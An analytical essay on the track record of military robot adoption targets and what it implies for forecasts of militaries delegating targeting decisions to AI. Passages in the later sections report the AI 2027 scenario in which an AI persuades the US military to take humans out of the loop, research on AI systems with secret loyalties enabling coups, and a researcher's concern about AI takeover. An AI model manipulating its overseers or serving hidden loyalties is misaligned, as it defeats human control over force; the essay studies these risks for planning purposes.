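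The successes are also slightly less impressive as forecasts than they appear. When the Army forecast its 4,000 robots, it was largely reporting its own orders, so its accuracy shows little about anyone's ability to foresee a new kind of machine.

### Whether military robotics is unusual

People are bad at forecasting most technology, so a hit rate of 21 percent is not as bad as it sounds. Studies of forecasting accuracy give a rough idea of what is normal, although their results vary a lot with the standard they use.

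Kott and Perconti report the most favourable result. Ten Army scientists made 637 assessments of the 81 forecasts for 2020, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about handling information (sensors, cyber weapons and command systems) averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout got full marks from seven of its nine graders.

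These scores are so much higher than the ones for robot targets mainly because a single working machine anywhere could meet the study's standard. The forecasters of the 1990s were right about robot scouts by that standard, but ordinary US Army units still don't have one that can fight. Kott and Perconti were also civilian officials at the Army's own research laboratory, with an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending, and all their graders were Army employees.

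In a book published in 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution predicted how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020, rating each expected advance "moderate", "high" or "revolutionary". A moderate advance meant improving by at most a few tens of percent, and a revolutionary one meant doing important things that had been impossible. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, kept 19 of the 29 ratings, lowered seven and raised three, and gave himself an A-minus.

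That may be a little generous. After his corrections, 24 of the 29 technologies are "moderate", so a forecaster who had written "moderate" every time would have got 24 right, five more than O'Hanlon did. But that forecaster would have missed computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon correctly called revolutionary. O'Hanlon also revised his ratings for all eight technologies he had put in the middle category. Seven had advanced more slowly than he expected, and he raised the eighth, robotics, to revolutionary.

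In the same year that Congress set a goal for robots that proved far too high, O'Hanlon, a careful sceptic, made a forecast that proved too low. He had looked at technologies one by one and underestimated what small, cheap computers would do in combination with other parts. He also credits the wars after 2001 with giving the military life-or-death reasons to innovate. Yet he writes that drones and other robots mostly filled niches and did not displace older systems. That is consistent with his forecast having been too low, because a machine can do something new and important while remaining a small share of the force.

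O'Hanlon's book was the largest single source for Kott and Perconti's list, contributing to 33 of the statements, so the two studies' results are not really independent evidence that military forecasts do well.

Older forecasts show a similar split between computers and everything else. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication came true, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field, including defence. Military robots depend on both kinds of technology, since their processors improve like computers but their tracks, batteries and radios don't.

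*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the strictest large study. Carie Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, most published between the 1960s and 1990, and could check the outcomes of 435. Using the same 30 percent allowance, or the forecaster's own date range if given, they counted 152 successes, or 35 percent. Technology forecasts had a similar success rate, 37 percent. The team estimated that random guessing would have scored 21 percent.

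Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but the rate for expert opinion is below the 21 percent for guessing. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and not finding this doesn't prove that expert opinion was better. The difference between methods matters for robots because most of the targets in the table came from officials' judgement or ambition. Gates, by contrast, was close to extending a trend, since the number of patrols was already growing fast.

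Mullins also found that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, but the calculation includes only events that eventually happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 187 had no such event. A forecast of a robot that was later cancelled would be among those 187, so the average would exclude the most over-optimistic forecasts, and forecasters could still be too hopeful overall.

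Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. A larger Pentagon-sponsored follow-up verified 1,055 forecasts and found the same pattern, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Civilian factory robots and cheap processors may account for some of this accuracy. Even so, the findings count against the idea that people's judgement is especially poor when the subject is robots.

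The nine long-range robot targets can be compared with these rates. If long-range technology forecasts succeed 14 percent of the time, the rate Kott and Perconti quote, there is a 40 percent chance that six unrelated efforts would all fail. At Mullins's 35 percent, the chance is about 8 percent. Neither rate is an exact match, because some of the robot targets were set only five to seven years ahead, and fielding a machine in quantity is harder than building one. The record for robots is poor, but six efforts are too few to show that it is worse than usual for technology forecasts.

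Weapons programmes without robots have failed in much the same way. War on the Rocks' *Top 10 Failed Defense Programs of the RMA Era* lists ten American projects that cost nearly $53 billion and fielded no production units. Future Combat Systems, first on the list at $19 billion, is the only one with a fleet of ground robots. The others include a howitzer, a helicopter, a swimming troop carrier, a laser mounted on an airliner and two satellite systems. The article attributes the failures to excessive requirements and designs too similar to existing equipment, two problems the strike aircraft also had. The RCV's crewed partner, the XM30, has also missed its date.

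A list of the worst failures shows that American weapons without robots can also arrive late or never, but it can't show how often programmes fail.

### Why famous cases give a biased hit rate

The 19 targets aren't a fair sample, though the comparison so far has treated them as one. People remember Congress's one-third target because it failed so visibly, and writers have quoted it for 26 years, while the Army's correct forecast of 4,000 robots survives in an old newspaper article. Gates announced his successful drone target in a speech that became famous because he also used it to cancel the Army's new vehicles.

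The size of this bias depends on how much more likely a missed target is to enter the record than one that a military met. If it is three times as likely, the four hits and 15 misses in the record correspond to 12 hits for every 15 misses, a true hit rate of 44 percent. If it is only twice as likely, the true rate is 35 percent. If it is five times as likely, the true rate is 57 percent, and militaries meet more of their robot targets than they miss.

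Nobody has measured how much more memorable failures are than successes. But successes may be overrepresented too, because governments announce them and tend to say less about the rest. The Pentagon, for example, has stayed silent about Replicator's total. If hits were twice as likely as misses to stay on record, the true hit rate would fall to 12 percent. Among famous American programmes, though, which face auditors and a hostile press, failures seem more likely to be overrepresented.

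Vagueness also protects forecasters from being scored. The blogger Dan Luu scored well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, from Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, reports a similar problem with old forecasts in general. Congress looks worse than many armies partly because it set two numerical targets with deadlines.

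A more serious gap is that a hit rate for targets doesn't capture underestimates. Ukraine built more than twice as many drones in 2024 as Zelensky had promised, but the table scores his promise as if it had been exactly right. The first surge of FPV drones, in 2022 and 2023, isn't in the table because it came before any target for them. Kott and Perconti admit that they also didn't count technologies that arrived without a forecast, although they consider missing one just as serious as making a false prediction.

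Several specialists underestimated robots in print, including O'Hanlon, the three political scientists who played down drones in wars between states, and the Russian researcher who reported on the Uran-9. These underestimates are fewer and less well known than the missed targets, which may be why military robotics doesn't have a reputation for exceeding forecasts as well as falling short of them.

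The obvious remedy is to choose the documents first and then score every forecast in them. Mullins came close, though Open Philanthropy picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour and the team could not verify 43 percent of the usable forecasts. Doing the same for robots would mean scoring every dated statement in decades of military plans. Many would be easy to meet, like the US Army's 2017 promise to invest in automated convoys by 2020, so including them would raise the hit rate without making anyone better informed about robots.

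This kind of correction affects the long-range targets less. Militaries met none of the nine targets that looked five or more years ahead, and multiplying zero hits by three or five still gives zero. That figure would change only if someone found a military that named a number of robots at least five years in advance and had them on time.

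## What the record implies for forecasts of AI delegation

Militaries met none of the nine robot targets set five or more years ahead. Today's predictions about military AI come mostly from AI researchers rather than defence ministries, and the most important ones are about which decisions officers will leave to software. The more that handing over a decision resembles buying a vehicle, the more reason the missed targets give to expect these predictions to come true late or not at all.

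### What forecasters now expect

The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds an AI far more capable than any human. In late 2026 the Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". By the end of 2027 military leaders can consult OpenBrain's newest AI directly. In 2028, in the darker of the two endings, that AI convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and "top brass puts aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop".

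The story reverses the order Congress had in mind in 2000. Officers first come to depend on an AI adviser, then give it authority, and factories turn out a million robots a month only after that. Slow robot deliveries would therefore delay the last stage but not necessarily the handover of authority.

The forecasters called 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They have since revised their dates in both directions. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.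 In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened its authors' timelines only slightly.

A much bigger change came on November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That would include most of what a headquarters staff does, but a general would still have to decide to give the AI that work.

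In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn about what could happen after militaries delegate to AI. A leader who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that did their jobs might not refuse, particularly if they were loyal only to the head of an institution or had secret loyalties built in. A small group could also gain sole access to the most powerful systems. Because this warning is conditional, nobody can score it like a dated target.

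The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

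None of these works relies on the history of military robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues do use a military precedent, the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, which is good evidence that industry can multiply its output within a few years when a government pays for it. But those aircraft had crews, so the precedent is not evidence about delegation.

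Davidson and colleagues draw mainly on past coups. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with how people stage a coup without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on civilian technology and explicitly exclude military AI, partly because so much of it is classified. Quoting their essay as a forecast about armies therefore goes beyond its scope, although its reasoning about mistakes with serious consequences seems to fit weapons well.

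### How quickly militaries have taken up AI software

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. The site had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million six months later (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It had almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by late September more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

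About 3 million military and civilian staff have access to the site (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and two-thirds of them used it in its best reported week, less than ten months after it opened. Military robots have never spread this quickly. Even with its successful ground robots, the Army took about four years to go from 22 to 5,000.

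The counts are not strictly comparable. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, says only that 1.5 million workers use the site. If that many people used it every day in June, 2 million in a week in September is modest growth. A person who asks one question also counts the same as one who uses the software all day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, gives a more informative figure, because it counts only power users, who make up just a sixth of those with access.

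These models have little or no authority. The use in Hale's headline, writing reports to Congress, is typical office work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the site on August 31, after months of security testing, for unclassified work only. Militaries plan strikes on classified networks, so a chatbot limited to unclassified office work is far from being used as a weapon.

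Even this launch was about eight weeks later than forecast. In mid-June OpenAI, which supplies the product, had expected it in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The company was forecasting only about three weeks ahead. Still, the delay was trivial next to those of the robot programmes, and it did not end in cancellation.

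Targeting software has fewer users but matters more. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them to weapons. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. That month the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion. NATO had bought its own version in the spring, about six months after deciding what it needed.

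Maven suggests targets and people approve them, but how closely they can check each one depends on how many arrive. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's CSET studied an American corps that used Maven, and reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Those 20 people cannot examine each target as closely as 2,000 did, so the software must be doing much of the sifting. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, as some Israeli officers said they had with Lavender, could approve 180 an hour and still be recorded as a human in the loop.

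### Whether the old misses are a fair guide

Militaries missed most of their deadlines for adopting robots. The same ministries, with the same budgets, lawyers and habits, will decide what AI is allowed to do. Forecasters should therefore expect AI delegation to arrive later than enthusiasts say, if at all.

The claim about past misses is sound for long-range targets but weaker for short-range ones, since militaries met four out of ten of those. The scene in which generals drop their objections is set about a year and a half after December 2026, so it is a short-range forecast. That helps the forecast less than the success rate suggests, because nearly all the short-range targets that militaries met were for equipment troops were already using. Officers already use targeting software, but they do not yet let it attack on its own.

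The forecasters' motives also differ. Many robotization targets came from officials who wanted the machines or companies that hoped to sell them, so wishful thinking probably explains part of the error. Kokotajlo and Davidson describe outcomes they want to prevent, and they have no budget to defend. They could still exaggerate to get attention, as John Warner did for a different cause.

Recent forecasts about AI itself have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasters. AI scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast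 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

According to Todd, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) underestimated AI's abilities the most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. So the people who underestimated AI's abilities still judged its wider effects about right. Delegation in war depends on both what AI can do and what institutions do with it, so it isn't obvious whose record to trust more.

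Going through the obstacles makes it easier to judge how similar AI delegation is to the old programmes. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Obstacle | Robot vehicles | Targeting software at a headquarters | Drones that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing rough ground | Major | None | None |
| Keeping a radio link | Major | Some, for collecting data | Little after launch |
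| Building enough equipment | Major | Little | Some, though armies already have the drones |
| Telling a target from everything else | Some, since people aimed the guns | Major | Major |
| Testing, legal review and trust | Major if armed | Major if nobody checks the results | Major |

Mud and broken radio links caused many of the failures of the Army's large robots, but neither will stop software that runs on computers a headquarters already owns. Recognizing a target correctly is still hard, and it matters more than it did for the older robots because their operators chose the targets.

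### Obstacles that remain

Military robots were slow to arrive partly because an army has to write a contract, test the product, get legal approval and persuade soldiers to rely on it. Those steps still take time. A president ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, but the revision was due in September and has not appeared publicly three months later. Weapons that depend on it may be delayed as well.

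Testing may become harder as AI improves. Testers can measure whether a robot crosses a field much more easily than whether software will recognize a surrendering soldier in circumstances nobody thought to test. An enemy will also try to create such circumstances, for example with decoys, and will have every reason to keep them secret beforehand.

Militaries can also lose trust in a system over minor faults. The Army gave up on SWORDS after a few uncommanded movements that hurt nobody. A language model that invented a target would probably do more harm to its reputation, particularly if allied troops were at that location. Commanders can also trust software too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and they may not discover the mistake until afterwards.

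AI is also weakest at tasks that require this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor told reporters that such failures on open-ended tasks were no surprise. Deciding whether an attack is worth the likely civilian deaths is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, because no automatic check can determine who was right.

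### Why delegation could come sooner

The main reason to expect a different result this time is how fast AI is improving. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

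If that pace continued for another two years, time horizons would double between six and seven times, making them about 100 times longer. No component of the Future Combat Systems robots improved nearly this fast. An army that chose its software in 2026 and fielded it in 2028 would be using something badly out of date, which gives it a reason either to buy faster or to keep delaying the choice. But the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and no one has shown that battlefield judgement improves at the same pace.

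AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless call this report the biggest reason for their November revision. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4 percent.

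AI could also shorten weapons programmes by speeding up design and programming, but the other stages would limit the gain. Suppose a typical 12-year American programme consists of three years of design and programming and nine years of contracting, building and testing. If AI did the design and programming ten times faster, the programme would still take 9.3 years. Nor can AI supply the motors and batteries that the Pentagon's small-drone makers were short of this summer.

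Letting a drone pick its own targets may require only new software on a machine the army already has, and most of that work is design and programming. AI could therefore speed up delegation more than robotization, although in Ukraine robotization advanced faster.

Rivalry pushes in the same direction. In September, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Thomas Adams made much the same argument about speed in 2001. War has not yet confirmed that argument in the case of attacks, since Russia and Ukraine responded to jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. But the cable solved a communications problem, and it would not help a side that had plenty of drones but too few pilots.

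Delegation can also happen without a programme or even a decision. A commander who finds that the software is right 99 times in 100 will probably check it less carefully the next month. That change needs no money from Congress and has no deadline. The record of robot targets reveals little about how often this happens, because it includes only announced targets.

### A worked estimate

Numbers make it easier to see how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. One example is the claim that by the end of 2030, at least one major military will routinely let software choose and attack targets in offensive strikes without a person approving each one. The claim excludes missile defence because navies already allow this with their defensive guns.

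Militaries have met four of 19 robot targets since 2000, or 21 percent, which gives starting odds of 4 to 15. A forecaster updates these odds by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim will come true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim will not. The two ratios used here are illustrative guesses.

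AI is improving fast, and millions of military staff already have it on their computers. Suppose this evidence is three times as likely if the claim comes true as if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. However, after almost five years of war, Russia and Ukraine still have people choose nearly all targets, despite strong reasons to automate. Suppose this evidence is half as likely if the claim comes true as if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.5.

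Multiplying gives 4/15 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.4. Odds of 0.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent.

The same evidence leads to very different answers from other starting points.

| Reference class | Record | Starting chance | After both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot targets set five or more years ahead | None of about six separate efforts | 13% | 18% |
| All robot targets since 2000 | 4 of 19 | 21% | 29% |
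| Robot targets for a war the force was already fighting | 3 of 7 | 43% | 53% |
| Forecasts about computers and communication made in 1967 | About 80% came true | 80% | 86% |

The top row's rate is one in eight. There were no hits in six attempts, but success is still possible, so a standard correction adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss. The wartime row includes SWORDS, the Army's 4,000 ground robots, Robert Gates's drone patrols and four Ukrainian targets. The bottom row is Albright's figure for Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's predictions.

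Two forecasters who agree on all the evidence would reach 18 percent if they treated AI delegation as another vehicle programme and 86 percent if they treated it as software. Changing the ratios affects the estimate less. Doubling the first ratio from 3 to 6 would raise the estimate based on all robot targets from 29 to 44 percent, and halving it to 1.5 would lower the estimate to 17 percent.

The 86 percent estimate is too high, however, because it counts the same evidence twice. AI's rapid spread over existing networks is the main reason for choosing the software class, and the first likelihood ratio already includes it. Without that ratio, the estimate falls to 67 percent. Kahn and Wiener's predictions also had until the end of the century to come true, and they were mostly about what machines could do rather than what generals would allow.

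The lower estimates have flaws too. Each robot target applied to one particular force, while any major military could make this claim come true, which should raise the starting probability. But Gates and Zelensky had money and staff devoted to meeting their targets, and nobody has adopted this claim as a target, which should lower it.

The table has no class of dated forecasts about delegation because hardly any exist. The estimates from the two middle rows, 29 and 53 percent, seem the most defensible. The wartime figure should get extra weight because the countries most likely to delegate first are at war now. But a range this wide is mainly a reason not to be confident in either direction.

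### Late forecasts and false ones

A forecast can be right about an event and wrong about its date, as when something predicted for 2028 happens in 2032. The Navy's forecast for its carrier tanker was wrong about the date, as the wait has grown from about six years to 11, but the aircraft exists and flies. The Air Force had no unmanned strike aircraft of the kind Congress wanted in 2010, but it ordered armed drone fighters into production in 2026.

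Forecasters can therefore use the robot record to lengthen the wait instead of cutting the probability. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and put the generals' change of heart in about mid-2028, 39 months later. If events ran at 65 percent of the story's pace, the wait would be 60 months and the date would be spring 2030. Todd gives the overall pace so far as 70 to 90 percent, and at 90 percent the date would be late 2028. If the wait stretched as much as the Navy's tanker has slipped, the date would be early 2031. All three dates fall within the next five years.

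This method understates forecasters' errors because it uses only programs that survived. The tanker was late, but Future Combat Systems was cancelled, so no multiplier could have predicted when its armed robots would arrive. The military part of the story may also move at a different speed from the part about AI companies. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speedup of research is now about five months ahead of the story's schedule, while the Pentagon has yet to publish its new rules.

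The significance of a missed date depends partly on whether the underlying ability is still improving. In 2024 the Army's robots still needed frequent human help off-road, as they had two decades earlier. A forecaster in 2015 had little reason to think that one more year would change that. When an ability doubles every few months, a missed date is much weaker evidence that the event will never happen.

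### Why planning depends on the early chances

A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters could both give 2038 as the median date for the claim in the worked estimate, while one sees a 3 percent chance that it comes true by 2030 and the other sees a 25 percent chance. They should give a defence ministry very different advice, even though their median dates are the same.

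Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on test ranges, records of what weapons did and why, and reliable ways for operators to stop them. Suppose this would prevent $20 billion of harm if delegation came by 2030, and would be wasted otherwise. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the chance of delegation by 2030 is above 5 percent. Every estimate in the table is well above that, including the one that treats AI like the failed vehicle programs. On these invented figures, the spending is justified whether a forecaster gives more weight to the Army's failures or to GenAI.mil.

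The risk of a coup makes the chances of early automation matter even more. A group might be able to seize a capital with only a few automated units that follow orders without question. Forecasts of the average share of a force that will be automated, like Congress's one-third, would miss this danger because it could arise when the share is only 1 percent.

Some people think there is far less time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause. The round-up also covers the many sceptics. A planner who doubts Christiano could still prepare for a small chance that he is right, though how much to spend depends on how small that chance is.

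Acting early also has drawbacks. Even a very unlikely disaster can seem to justify any expense if it is bad enough, so a planner has to weigh a measure's price against the actual odds. Rules written for the wrong technology may be useless for the one that arrives. Governments that expect their rivals to delegate to AI soon may also rush to do it first, which is how Adams thought human control would disappear. Good records and a working off switch carry less of this risk than a crash programme to build autonomous weapons, and they would be useful for the semi-autonomous drones that armies already have.

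Safeguards also take time to develop, and they can fall as far behind schedule as weapons do. Governments, for example, had still not agreed on a ban on autonomous weapons by 2025. If delegation came in 2030, a country that had waited for clear signs of it before starting work on safeguards would probably finish them several years too late.
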